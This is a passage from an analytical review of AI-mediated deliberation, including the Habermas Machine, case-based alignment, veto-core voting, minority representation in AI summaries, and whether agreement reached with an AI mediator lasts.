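OpenAI reports that participants perceived methods as more democratic and fair when the methods showed how strongly people felt and gave everyone an equal say, meaning the same number of tokens. A group could use quadratic voting and still give some members more tokens, so the voting rule and the distribution of power are separate choices.

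*Aligning AI with Public Values*, a later study from 2024 with 114 participants, used separate survey questions for these choices. Participants rated whether the voting method was fair, whether the distribution of voting power was equitable, and whether that distribution could lead to unexpected outcomes. Separate ratings are more informative than a single question about satisfaction, because someone might like being able to express strong feelings but object to other people having more tokens. These ratings still measure perceptions, though. To see how a method affected minorities, researchers would have to compare the decisions that the same group reached under different rules.

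### Judging cases instead of principles

The Case Law team modelled its process on courts, which often settle disputes by comparing them with earlier ones. *Case Repositories*, the team's 2023 paper, describes the four steps. The organisers collect "seed" cases, questions that someone might ask an AI system in a particular field. Experts in workshops then identify the features that should affect the answer. A language model uses these features to write variations on the cases, and members of the public judge and improve them.

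For example, a seed case might be a tenant asking whether to sue a landlord who has kept her deposit. Lawyers might say the answer depends on where she lives, how much money is at stake and whether a deadline is near. The model could then write one version with a small deposit and plenty of time, and another in which her right to sue expires tomorrow. People might want a chatbot to give general information in the first case and urge immediate action in the second.

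To make the choice concrete, the team wrote five response templates, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes as ranging from a warning that the question violated content policy to a specific answer with facts. The method could reveal disagreements about words like "respectful" that a vote on principles hides.

It can also find agreement where a vote on principles would fail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, whose author later began collaborating with the team, argues that people can agree on the right response to a case even if they could never agree on a general rule. One person might want the tenant to get a direct answer because she has a right to information, and another because bad advice from friends would be worse. A record of the chosen response would show that they agree but not why, so evaluators would also need their explanations.

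There is no mathematical guarantee that the collected cases cover the important situations, or that agreement on one case will carry over to the next. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes how a person or an AI system could use the collection by retrieving similar past cases, selecting the ones that apply and basing a new judgment on them. Selecting the right precedents also takes judgment, because two cases can look alike but differ in a detail that matters.

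Klingefjord and colleagues object that the case-based approach requires someone to decide in advance who counts as an expert. This is a fair criticism of the workshops, since a feature that no expert mentions might never appear in the variations. It applies less to the final judgments, because the public takes part in those and can improve the cases. The organisers could set some cases aside, ask people to judge them, and check whether the precedents predict those judgments better than a list of principles does.

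## Whether minority objections changed the statements

The Habermas Machine offers the best evidence on whether minority objections change a statement, because the people who object to a draft also judge the revision.

### Revisions that members preferred

Tessler and colleagues had three sets of groups, 1,692 people in all, choose between the winning first drafts and the winning revisions. Participants chose the revision 68%, 64% and 66% of the time, and the preference remained when the researchers controlled for length.

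People might have preferred the revision simply because they saw it later, or because the effort of criticising the first draft made them value the result more. To rule this out, the researchers ran a separate experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as usual, but the machine wrote some of the new statements without receiving them. Participants ranked the statements written with the critiques higher than those written without them. A difference this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand.

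This is good evidence that the critiques improved the text for the group as a whole. It doesn't show whose critiques made the difference, because the machine received the majority's and the minority's together. The critiques could also have helped in two ways, since the drafting model used them to write new statements and the reward model used them to predict how each person would rank those statements.

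The percentages are averages over all members, and very different outcomes for dissenters can produce the same average. In groups split three to two, the overall figure is 66% if 90% of the majority and 30% of the minority prefer the revision. It is also 66% if 50% of the majority and 90% of the minority prefer it. The main article gives no separate figure for members who started in the minority.

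### How much weight the minority carried

Tessler and colleagues also measured where the texts stood on the line between "yes" and "no" for each question. The two ends of this line, the position axis, are the embeddings of opposite sentences, for example one in favour of raising taxes and one against. To place any other text, the researchers projected its embedding onto the line, which means finding the point on the line closest to it. If y and n are the embeddings of the "yes" and "no" sentences, and t is the embedding of the text, then:

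position = (t − n) · (y − n) / |y − n|²

On this scale, the "no" sentence is at 0 and the "yes" sentence is at 1.

The next step was a regression to find the weighted average of members' opinions that best reproduces the position of the group statement. The weights add up to 1, and the minority weight is the total for the members who started on the smaller side.

In the invented voting-age group, suppose the opinions of Ana, Ben and Dev average 0.80 on the axis, and those of Chloe and Ewa average 0.15. Counting all five people equally gives 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.54. A draft at 0.54 has a minority weight of 0.40, which matches the minority's share of the group. A revision at 0.475 would have a minority weight of 0.50. One statement isn't enough to determine five separate weights, so the researchers estimated them across many groups with the same split and averaged the results.

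Minorities in the study made up 29% of their groups on average. The first drafts gave them a weight of 0.29, and the revisions gave them 0.36. Given the reported standard error of 0.03, the true figure for the revisions is probably between 0.30 and 0.42. The revisions therefore gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, but the difference may have been small. Almost all of the machine's statements (96%) fell within the range of the group members' own opinions.

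Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision then moves towards the minority. The figures fit this account and are evidence against the worry that a machine built to win approval will simply favour the majority. The outside raters found that the machine had no significant advantage over human mediators in including the minority view, but they were judging statements from an experiment without critiques, so their finding doesn't contradict the result for revisions.

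### What the position score leaves out

The axis is a rough measure of stance. The position of people's written opinions on the axis correlated with their own ratings of the issue at r = 0.64, accounting for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. This is good enough for an average over hundreds of groups but not for judging a single statement.

More importantly, a text's stance doesn't reveal which reasons it addresses. The table shows three invented revisions that might follow Ewa's objection about parents' influence, and how each would probably score.

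| Revised statement | Likely movement towards "no" | What happens to Ewa's objection |
|---|---|---|
| "The country should consider lowering the voting age." | Some | It is missing |
| "We should lower the voting age, although some of us worry about parents' influence." | A little | The text mentions it but doesn't answer it |
| "We should lower the voting age and let pupils vote at school, away from their parents." | Hardly any | The proposal changes to meet it |

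The revision that helps Ewa most would probably increase the minority weight less than other revisions would. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* acknowledges a related problem, calling the embedding measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ideas and framings, not just a mixture of what people wrote at the start.

The minority weight also combines Chloe's and Ewa's influence, so it would be the same if the revision used everything Chloe wrote and nothing Ewa wrote. Tessler and colleagues write in their summary that the machine "prominently incorporated dissenting voices". Their regression supports the narrower claim that revised statements on average leaned further towards the minority's stance than the minority's size would predict.

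### Which side gained members

Participants moved towards the majority on balance, although the statements moved towards the minority. Members disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the three main sets of groups. Depending on the set, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%.

Tessler and colleagues take the gains on both sides as a sign that minority positions could flourish, but the two ranges understate the majority's pull. In a group split four to one, four people could switch to the minority and only one to the majority. If everyone were equally likely to switch, minorities would have grown more often than majorities. Minorities grew less often, so each dissenter was probably much more likely to switch than each member of the majority. An exact calculation is difficult because people who started out neutral could join either side without anyone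 switching.

Some of these dissenters may have been persuaded, and others may have given in. The researchers tested whether people moved towards the majority because they kept reading statements on its side. They found no relationship between how many such statements a group saw and how far its members moved, so repetition alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the test can't show whether anyone had answered the dissenters' objections before they changed their minds.

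### A guarantee for every group

Chooi and colleagues argue that an average minority weight of 0.36 across the experiments is not enough, because a particular minority might still have no influence. They attribute this problem to the Schulze method, which lets even a slight majority override everyone else. Instead, they propose the proportional veto core, a standard from Hervé Moulin's work on voting in the early 1980s. It consists of the statements that no coalition can block, where larger coalitions have more blocking power.

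Suppose there are n people and m statements. A coalition T can block a statement if there is a set S of other statements that every member of T prefers to it, and:

|S| / m > 1 − |T| / n

Two people in a group of five are 40% of the group, so to block a draft they must both prefer the same set of more than 60% of the drafts to it. The Habermas Machine has 16 drafts, and 60% of 16 is 9.6, so Chloe and Ewa can block a draft if they both prefer the same ten others. The table gives the number of drafts required for each size of coalition.

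| People in the coalition | Other drafts they must all prefer | Most drafts they can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | 15 |

Suppose six of the 16 drafts call for lowering the voting age immediately. Ana, Ben and Dev rank these six at the top, followed by a draft that would lower the age once schools teach politics. Chloe and Ewa rank the six at the bottom. Under the Schulze method, one of the six wins, because each of them beats each of the other ten drafts by three votes to two.

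The veto core instead leaves only the schools draft. Chloe and Ewa both prefer the same ten drafts to any of the six, so they can block all six. Ana, Ben and Dev can block the nine drafts they rank below the schools draft, because all three prefer the same seven drafts to those nine. The schools draft is the majority's favourite among the drafts that the minority prefers to immediate change.

A group can find a statement in the core without checking every coalition. In a procedure based on Moulin's, the five members take turns striking out the remaining draft they like least. After each member has struck out three, one draft is left, and it is always in the core. The Habermas Machine could run the same procedure on its predicted rankings.

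The veto core covers every possible coalition, while group-aware consensus protects only the opinion groups that an algorithm has found. But Ewa can block only her three least favourite drafts by herself, and joining with Chloe helps little if they dislike different drafts. The guarantee is also weaker with fewer statements. According to Chooi and colleagues, the real participants ranked four. With four statements and five people, two members can block only a statement that they both rank last, and one member can't block anything. Finally, a veto removes disliked statements but doesn't add anything. In the example, the schools draft wins even though it doesn't mention parents.

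### Simulated voters and the choice of drafts

Chooi and colleagues tested voting methods on simulated people. For each topic, a language model simulated 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote one statement for each of them and ranked all the statements from each person's point of view. Each method chose a winner using only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers then checked the winner against the full set.

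The critical epsilon measures how far the strongest coalition exceeds what it needs to block the winner. If 30% of people all prefer the same 75% of statements to the winner, the two shares add up to 105%, so the coalition exceeds the 100% threshold by 0.05. A score of 0 means that no coalition can block the winner.

On abortion, the Schulze method scored 0.0108 on average, compared with 0.0008 for a method designed to find the veto core. Choosing the statement with the most first places scored 0.0865, worse than picking one at random (0.0609). On the other five topics, the Schulze method scored between 0.003 and 0.004. As the theory predicts, the Schulze method sometimes chooses statements that a coalition could block, but the violations were small, averaging about one percentage point on abortion. These results come from a model's impersonations, and real minorities may be more or less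 united.

The researchers also asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement itself, first for a mixed population and then for an all-conservative one. The table shows the average scores for abortion. Lower scores are better.

| How the statement was chosen or written | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Method designed to find the veto core | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| GPT, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
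| GPT, given 20 of the voters' statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| GPT, given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

GPT's consensus statement suited the mixed population well, but its statement for conservative voters was easier to block than a random one, even when GPT was given 20 of those voters' own statements. A mediator that relies on a general-purpose model could therefore write poor compromises for a group whose views are far from the model's usual middle ground. Voting among the drafts can't fix this if they all have the same slant.

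The veto core has this problem too, because a coalition's power depends on which drafts are available. Suppose 12 of the 16 drafts had called for lowering the voting age immediately. Chloe and Ewa could have blocked at most six of those. Ana, Ben and Dev could have blocked the four that didn't, so the winner would have called for immediate change.

Chooi and colleagues see an advantage in this dependence when the offensive statements are rare. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one summary that insults a minority. Under the Schulze method, the insulting summary can win if a slight majority prefers it, because having many near-copies doesn't help the neutral summaries. Under the veto core, any coalition of more than 1% of the people can block it if they all prefer the other 99. The researchers add that voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable.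 They suggest, among other options, picking members at random and having the model write a statement from each one's perspective.

The Habermas Machine had no such safeguard. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the developers only made sure that the model didn't propose the same draft twice. The essay recommends that drafts reflect the group's range of views in proportion, and notes that a different voting rule could give minorities more weight. It also warns that the reward model may predict some people's rankings less accurately, such as those of people who don't write in standard English. A veto based on wrong predictions could block drafts those people accept and let through drafts they object to.

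### Minority opinions in AI summaries

Language models may also leave out unusual opinions when they summarise many opinions at once. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced a dataset called DeliberationBank to measure this. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary, including how well it represented them. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings, then scored summaries by 18 language models with it.

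The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes were counted as the minority, whether or not their opinion was actually less common. Summaries represented these people less well, by as much as 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question on tariff policy and by about 0.02 for an open question about how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores.

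The researchers also used embeddings to define minorities by how unusual their opinions were. On tariffs, they looked for people who shared a common stance but held it for uncommon reasons. One participant, for example, thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Summaries also represented these opinions less well, by 0.03 on average for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap almost disappeared.

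This kind of minority matters for the Habermas Machine because Ewa's argument about parents could be such an uncommon reason. A measure of stance would place her next to Chloe and would not detect the loss of her reason.

Most people who felt they were in the minority did not hold unusual opinions. Of everyone in either group, fewer than one in ten were in both. Some people who felt isolated had expressed quite common views, while the participant who made the unusual argument linking tariffs to race didn't see themselves as part of a minority. An evaluation will therefore miss many people who feel like dissenters if it relies on an algorithm to find dissenters, and many unusual arguments if it relies on people's own reports.

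Unlike Habermas Machine statements, these summaries drew on up to 1,000 opinions, and no one voted on drafts or wrote critiques. The scores came from a model whose judgments correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48), although general-purpose language models did much worse. A mediator's drafting model may share the tendency these gaps show, but the results don't show how much critiques can correct it.

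### Scoring a statement by its least satisfied member

Another approach is to judge a statement by the rating from the person who likes it least. Suppose five people rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 6 and 1, and another 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4. The first has the higher average (5.6 against 4.6), but the second has the higher minimum (4 against 1).

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) use a beam search that builds a statement one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it keeps the four unfinished versions that score best for the least satisfied member.

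The score is a measure called perplexity. A language model receives one member's opinion and instructions to write a statement that reflects it. The researchers then calculate how surprising the actual group statement would be as the model's output:

perplexity for a member = e^(−average log-probability of each word or word part)

Low perplexity means the statement resembles what the model would have written for that member. The statement's final score is its highest perplexity for any member. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, the beam search averaged 2.87 and the original Habermas Machine 15.69. A version of the Habermas Machine using ordinary prompts scored 9.67, and choosing the best of four drafts from a language model scored 6.35.

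Much of this large difference may have nothing to do with the members. The beam search optimised the same score that the researchers used to judge it, and Llama 3.1 8B both wrote its statements and calculated the score. The original statements came from Chinchilla, and Blair and Larson acknowledge that Llama would assign a lower probability to Chinchilla's style whatever the content. No participants judged the new statements. The researchers found a positive but rather low correlation between a similar score and the ratings of 42 people. They recommend treating such statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

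The experiment is more useful as a proposal for what to report. The Habermas Machine study's data already include every participant's rating of each statement they saw, so anyone with the data could find the lowest rating in each group and check whether it rose after the critiques. This would show more about people like Ewa than the group's average does, but not whether the revision had addressed her objection.

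### When an AI passes on the objection

An objection can reach the group in full and still leave the person who raised it worse off. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Koreans in groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups used text chat to discuss business decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader. Their instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards an ambitious one. To make disagreement risky, the researchers told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, although everyone received the same amount.

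Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an AI regularly posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell whether the AI was passing on someone's view.

The table shows the juniors' average ratings on seven-point scales and the average number of characters they typed.

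| Juniors' results | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors with the private channel typed about 23% more characters than juniors without AI, but they felt less safe and more marginalised. The fall in psychological safety was much clearer than the increase in participation. The number of messages hardly changed, and the difference in characters was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. However, each AI condition had only 12 juniors, and all the participants were playing assigned roles.

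Interviews suggest why the relay backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors had hoped their opinions would carry more weight if the AI expressed them, but then watched the group dismiss them. One also complained that the AI had made their idea sound too formal. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, conclude that hiding the author protected the juniors from exposure but also took away their sense of ownership. The group's decision matched the seniors' preference in about 80% of cases, and neither form of AI support seemed to change this.

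The Habermas Machine's participants had less reason to ignore what the AI wrote, because nobody had power over anyone else's pay and everyone knew that the AI was working from the members' opinions. The experiment still bears on how to evaluate such systems, because an evaluator who only checked whether the AI had posted the juniors' objections would have counted the relay as a success.

### Following an objection from critique to revision

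Evaluators could use the traceability that Zaghouani calls for to test directly whether objections changed the statement. They would start by listing each separate objection in the critiques, before looking at the revision. Ewa's critique might contain two: that parents will influence young voters, and that the draft treats the change as settled.

People who don't know who wrote each objection would then record whether the revised statement omits it, mentions it, gives a reason against it or changes the proposal because of it. Tessler and colleagues removed everybody's critiques at once. Removing only Ewa's would isolate her influence, but the system would have to write several revisions with her critique and several without it, because its drafts vary even when the input stays the same.

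Finally, the evaluators would ask Ewa whether the revision describes her objection correctly and whether it addresses the objection. They would ask separately whether she agrees with the whole statement. Her answers about the objection matter because outsiders can misjudge what an objection was about. The evaluators would also need to check those answers against the text, because she might say she is satisfied just to end the session.

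Comparing the results for majority and minority members would show whether the system deals with both sides' objections equally well. Some of this work could begin without new experiments, because Tessler and colleagues have published the data they used to train and evaluate the machine. Asking objectors whether the system dealt with their objections would require new participants.

A good system wouldn't satisfy every objection. Ewa might be wrong about how much parents influence their children's votes, or meeting her demand might make the statement unacceptable to Ana and Ben. The revision could then state her concern and explain why most of the group wasn't convinced. An evaluator should record such a revision separately from one that omits her concern, even if Ewa gives both the same rating.

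## Whether the agreement lasted

Ewa might approve a statement revised to address her objection and still return to her old view within a week. A participant's approval of the text, her changed opinion on the issue, and her willingness to abide by the result could each last or fade separately after a session. Chloe could approve of the voting-age statement for years without ever favouring votes at 16, while Ewa could come to favour votes at 16 and later decide that the statement was badly argued. Either might accept a new law she dislikes because she thinks the group reached it fairly, or campaign against it despite having clicked "agree".

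Tessler and colleagues measured participants' opinions on the issues and their approval of the statements, both on the day of the session. No decision depended on the statements, so the experiments could not show whether people would abide by them.

### How far opinions moved during a session

The study measures opinion change using group agreement, the gap in percentage points between the shares of a group on each side of a question. The gap is 20 points in a group split three to two, 60 in a group split four to one, and 100 in a unanimous group. Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of groups, or about eight on average.

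A rise of eight points results if one group in five moves from a three-two split to a four-one split and the other four stay the same, which means one person in 25 has changed sides. More people may have switched, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A group split four to one becomes unanimous when one person changes sides, so this is a smaller change than it sounds. If 16% of groups became unanimous this way and nothing else changed, average group agreement would rise by a little over six points.

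The index also counts only which side of neutral each person is on, so it changes when someone moves from slightly against to slightly in favour, but not when they move from strongly against to slightly against. People near the middle can probably cross back just as easily, so some of the changes it records may be among the least likely to last.

Participants' own accounts also suggest that most opinions did not change. They reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds and a move towards the group's opinion in 30.1%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they thought that the final group statement expressed their current view best. Together, these figures imply that in at least 27% of rounds, people reported no change and still chose the group statement. The statement may have expressed their existing view better than they had managed in five minutes, or their views may have changed more than they noticed.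 If the wording was the main reason, their approval of the statement is weak evidence about whether the discussion changed their minds.

Tessler and colleagues also found that the more a person endorsed the final statement, the more the other members' starting positions influenced her final position. They suggest that a good statement allowed people to shift. The causation could also run the other way, since people who were already moving toward the group's view would find its statement easier to endorse.

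### Groups without a mediator

To test whether reading other people's opinions could have caused the shift without mediation, the researchers recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Group agreement hardly changed in these groups (it fell by 0.5 points, well within chance). This also makes it unlikely that agreement rose in the mediated groups just because people answered the same question twice.

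The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited these groups separately and the groups skipped the critique phase, so writing critiques might explain part of the difference. An exploratory result from the experiment with human mediators counts against that explanation. That experiment had no critique phase either, yet opinions converged to a similar extent in the rounds where the human's statement won. Tessler and colleagues think that mediation itself may bring people together, whoever does it. But the members in those rounds had also read a statement by the machine, and groups that liked their mediator's statement may have been readier to agree from the start.

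People in the comparison groups also couldn't reply to one another, so those groups are a weak stand-in for ordinary conversation. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected with an AI to prepare for a group discussion. The distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group shrank during the discussion in all three conditions, and shrank most among people who had prepared with the AI. Talking may therefore bring opinions closer even where reading does not, though the two studies used different measures.

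### A second survey within the hour

Participants in the Habermas Machine study took the second survey immediately after an hour-long session with three rounds of about 15 minutes each, so they rated each question again at most about half an hour after discussing it. Tessler and colleagues describe no later survey in their article. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, they conclude only that "some amount of belief change" occurred, which fits the evidence.

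The virtual citizens' assembly ran for longer, with three weekly sessions in April and May 2023. But participants discussed three new questions each week and rated them only before and after that week's session, so there was no later retest. Repeating the first week's questions in the third week would have provided a two-week follow-up with little extra work.

In the assembly, the researchers found some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. If a quarter of the gain on asylum later faded, support would fall to 48%, which is no longer a majority. The assembly also left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include, so participants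 might later have come across important arguments for the first time.

### Opinions that change from day to day

In a summary of its grant program, OpenAI reports that many teams found public opinion changing frequently, "even day-to-day". This suggests that opinions may be much less stable than a single session can show. However, the summary leaves out the teams' names, the questions, the size of the changes, and whether the teams asked the same people twice.

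If the teams asked different people each day, some variation was inevitable. Even if 60% of the public supports a rule and nobody ever changes their mind, two random samples of 300 people could easily differ by up to eight percentage points, and two samples of 1,000 could easily differ by four.

In the Collective Dialogues project, Konya and colleagues used a new sample at each stage of a run and revised the policy between stages. Participants in live sessions saw what share of the group agreed with their answers, while those who took part in their own time did not. A difference in results between two sessions could therefore come from different participants, a revised policy or a different format, even if nobody had changed their mind.

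Asking the same people again removes the differences between samples, but some people give inconsistent answers. If a fifth of respondents pick "yes" or "no" at random each time, about a tenth of all respondents will give a different answer the next day. The overall percentage will barely move, because the random switches mostly cancel out. To separate real change from this noise, researchers would need to ask the same people at least three times, because people who have really changed their minds should tend to stick with the new answer.

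The next step depends on why the answers changed. OpenAI suggests that a process should capture values that are hard to change, but also be sensitive enough, or recur often enough, to detect meaningful shifts. Frequent repetition makes sense if opinions really change. If the changes are mostly noise, it would lead developers to keep adjusting their models to random variation, and larger samples or better questions would help more. Participants' support for regularly updating the guidelines doesn't settle this, because the clause they supported was about new issues and better understanding.

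### What faded after a weekend of discussion

Research on deliberation among people offers a benchmark. "America in One Room" brought 523 registered US voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed five policy areas in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same surveys without attending. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed both groups for more than a year.

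They focused on 26 proposals on which Democrats and Republicans had started far apart. By the end of the weekend, the parties' average positions had moved significantly closer on 20 of them. The researchers also combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows the participants' average scores, as given in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*

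| Issue area | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The large shifts on immigration and foreign policy mostly disappeared. About a third of the overall movement seems to have lasted, including nearly all of the movement on health care. But when Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with the control group, the long-term effect on policy positions appeared to vanish. Without a control group, they might have attributed changes to the weekend that would have happened anyway.

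Ten months later, participants were still more likely than the control group to think their political opinions were worth listening to. Their general political knowledge was also higher, though it had not risen by the end of the weekend, so a survey taken only on the last day would have missed the gain.

The biggest difference was in how people intended to vote. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, and found that dropout had not noticeably changed how the two groups compared. The raw gap may still overstate the effect, because people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas could have differed from the control group from the start. A model based on people's initial characteristics and opinions predicted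 most participants' votes well, but underestimated support for Biden mainly among those with initial policy scores between 3 and 5.

These results give reason to doubt that an hour with the Habermas Machine changes opinions for long. The participants in Dallas had far more time, met one another and heard from experts, yet most of their policy shifts faded. However, they returned to a bitter election campaign, and shifts on a less contentious issue might last longer.

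### Follow-ups after AI-assisted discussions

Some researchers have surveyed people again after discussions that involved AI. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes an online successor to the Dallas event, with 962 participants and a control group of 661. The participants discussed climate and energy in 104 small video groups, where an automated moderator managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and stepped in when people were uncivil. Participants changed their answers significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions. They and the control group took another survey a year later, just before the 2022 midterm elections.

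The analysis of that last survey concerns voting and the importance of climate as an issue, so it doesn't show whether the policy positions lasted. Participants who considered climate important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, but there was hardly any such link in the control group. This suggests that the discussion had a lasting influence on how people connected the issue with their vote. The evidence is indirect, though, because deliberation may also have changed which people considered climate important. The AI didn't write a group statement, so there was none that participants could be asked to endorse again.

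*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter delay. Its 527 American participants argued for or against their own view on a political issue, most with a chatbot and some in an essay. Those who passed quality checks could return 14 days later for a second session, but it covered a different issue, so it couldn't show whether opinions on the first had lasted. The researchers did track empathy across the sessions, measured as people's general tendency to see things from others' perspectives.

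Polarization fell more immediately afterwards among people who argued for their own side with the chatbot. Those who argued against their own side showed no significant gain in empathy during either session, but their empathy scores rose in the two weeks between sessions. The rise was small and came from an unplanned analysis, and the comparison group without AI had only ten people. Even so, Zhu and colleagues raise the possibility that the method with the best immediate results may not be the best two weeks later, in which case developers who compare mediators using only same-day scores could pick the wrong one.

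Neither follow-up tested whether approval of an AI-drafted text lasted. The evidence for durable agreement through a system like the Habermas Machine therefore still comes only from surveys taken within an hour.

### Politics after the session

Agreement also has to last outside the experiment. In *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary that *Science* published alongside the study by Tessler and colleagues, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik questioned how much research on individuals can do for democracy. Ball's *Can science save democracy?* quotes their call for an equal focus on "political institutions, electoral rules, and the behaviour of elites".

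Even if all five members of the voting-age group still agree a year later, their agreement changes nothing if no parliament considers it. A party leader could also quickly divide them again by making the voting age a campaign issue. The Dallas participants moved back towards their old positions during an election campaign, which fits this concern, although the study can't show that the campaign caused the shift.

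The objection has less force for some of the other uses that Tessler and colleagues propose, such as contract negotiations. A contract can still bind a party who has come to regret it, because an institution enforces it. In such cases, whether people kept to the agreement matters more to the evaluation than whether they still like the wording.

People might also reconsider once they learn how the mediator works. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding design choices such as the ranking method. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but someone who approved of a statement because she thought the machine was neutral might withdraw her approval on learning that a different voting rule would have picked another draft.

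### An adequate test

To test whether agreement lasts, researchers could randomly assign groups to the mediator, to an unmediated discussion of the same length, or to surveys alone. They would ask everyone the same questions right after the session, two weeks later and six months later. They would ask separately whether participants approve of the statement, where they stand on the issue, and whether they would accept the statement as the basis for a decision. If a real decision followed, they could also record whether people kept to it.

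Evaluations would have to track individuals as well as group totals. Suppose Ewa switches sides during the session, which makes her group four to one in favour of votes at 16. A month later, she has switched back, but Chloe, who was opposed, now supports it. The group is still four to one in favour, even though the only person the session converted has returned to her old view.

Before the later votes, a random half of the participants would read strong arguments against the statement, and the other half would read something unrelated. This would show whether the agreement survives the kind of challenge people meet in ordinary politics. The arguments should come from several directions, because Ana might think a compromise does too little while Chloe thinks it does too much. The researchers could also explain to some participants how the system chose the winning draft, to test Cohen and Kugelberg's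 concern.

Dropout can make agreement look more stable than it is. If 800 of 1,000 people approve of their group's statement at first, and 560 of the 700 who return six months later approve, approval is 80% both times. But the true figure at six months would be 56% if everyone who stayed away now disapproved, and 86% if they all approved. Researchers should report this range and check whether the people who dropped out had been less favourable from the start. Fishkin and colleagues kept the problem small, as 491 of their 523 participants answered after ten months.

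Dropout is a bigger problem in small groups. If each person has an 80% chance of returning, independently of the others, only about a third of five-person groups will be complete. The test would also need many groups. In two of the three main sets in the Habermas Machine study, the rise in group agreement had a standard error of 1.9 points. If half of the eight-point rise lasted, the remaining four points would be barely distinguishable from zero in a set of that size, even before allowing for uncertainty in the control group.

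### When opinions ought to change

A high score on such a test would not always be a good sign. Ben's approval of the voting-age statement, which rests on his mistake about schools, may last for years if nobody corrects him. Ana might withdraw hers after reading convincing new research on how far parents influence young voters, and she would be right to reconsider. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* similarly treats change within a session as neither good nor bad in itself, since it could come from careful thought or from steering by the AI.

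A system that makes people keep approving a group statement whatever they learn would do well on a simple retest, but it would be harmful. Evaluators could therefore vary what people read before they vote again. Approval that falls after relevant new evidence but holds after an irrelevant or misleading message is more valuable than approval that never changes.

How long agreement needs to last also depends on its purpose. Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading opinions don't undermine a public consultation, because its aim is to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. A government deciding next week can use the results even if participants return to their old views by next year. But rules that will govern an AI model for years need more durable support or regular renewal.

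This defence works better for a weekend with experts than for the Habermas Machine's fifteen-minute rounds, because it depends on people having seriously considered the opposing arguments by the time they answer. If they have not, a later change of mind may be the first sign that they are thinking the question through.

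## Whether the reasons improved

Ben may continue to approve of the voting-age statement, but his reasons will be no better as long as he believes that every school already teaches politics.

"Better reasons" can refer to three things. The final text may contain a stronger argument, people may give each other better reasons during the discussion, or a person's conclusions may fit more closely with the facts and values she accepts. Improving one need not improve the others. A language model could write a strong argument about tax and the right to vote without correcting Ben's mistake. Ana and Chloe could have a good debate and then sign a bland sentence that includes none of their arguments.

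### What each project measured

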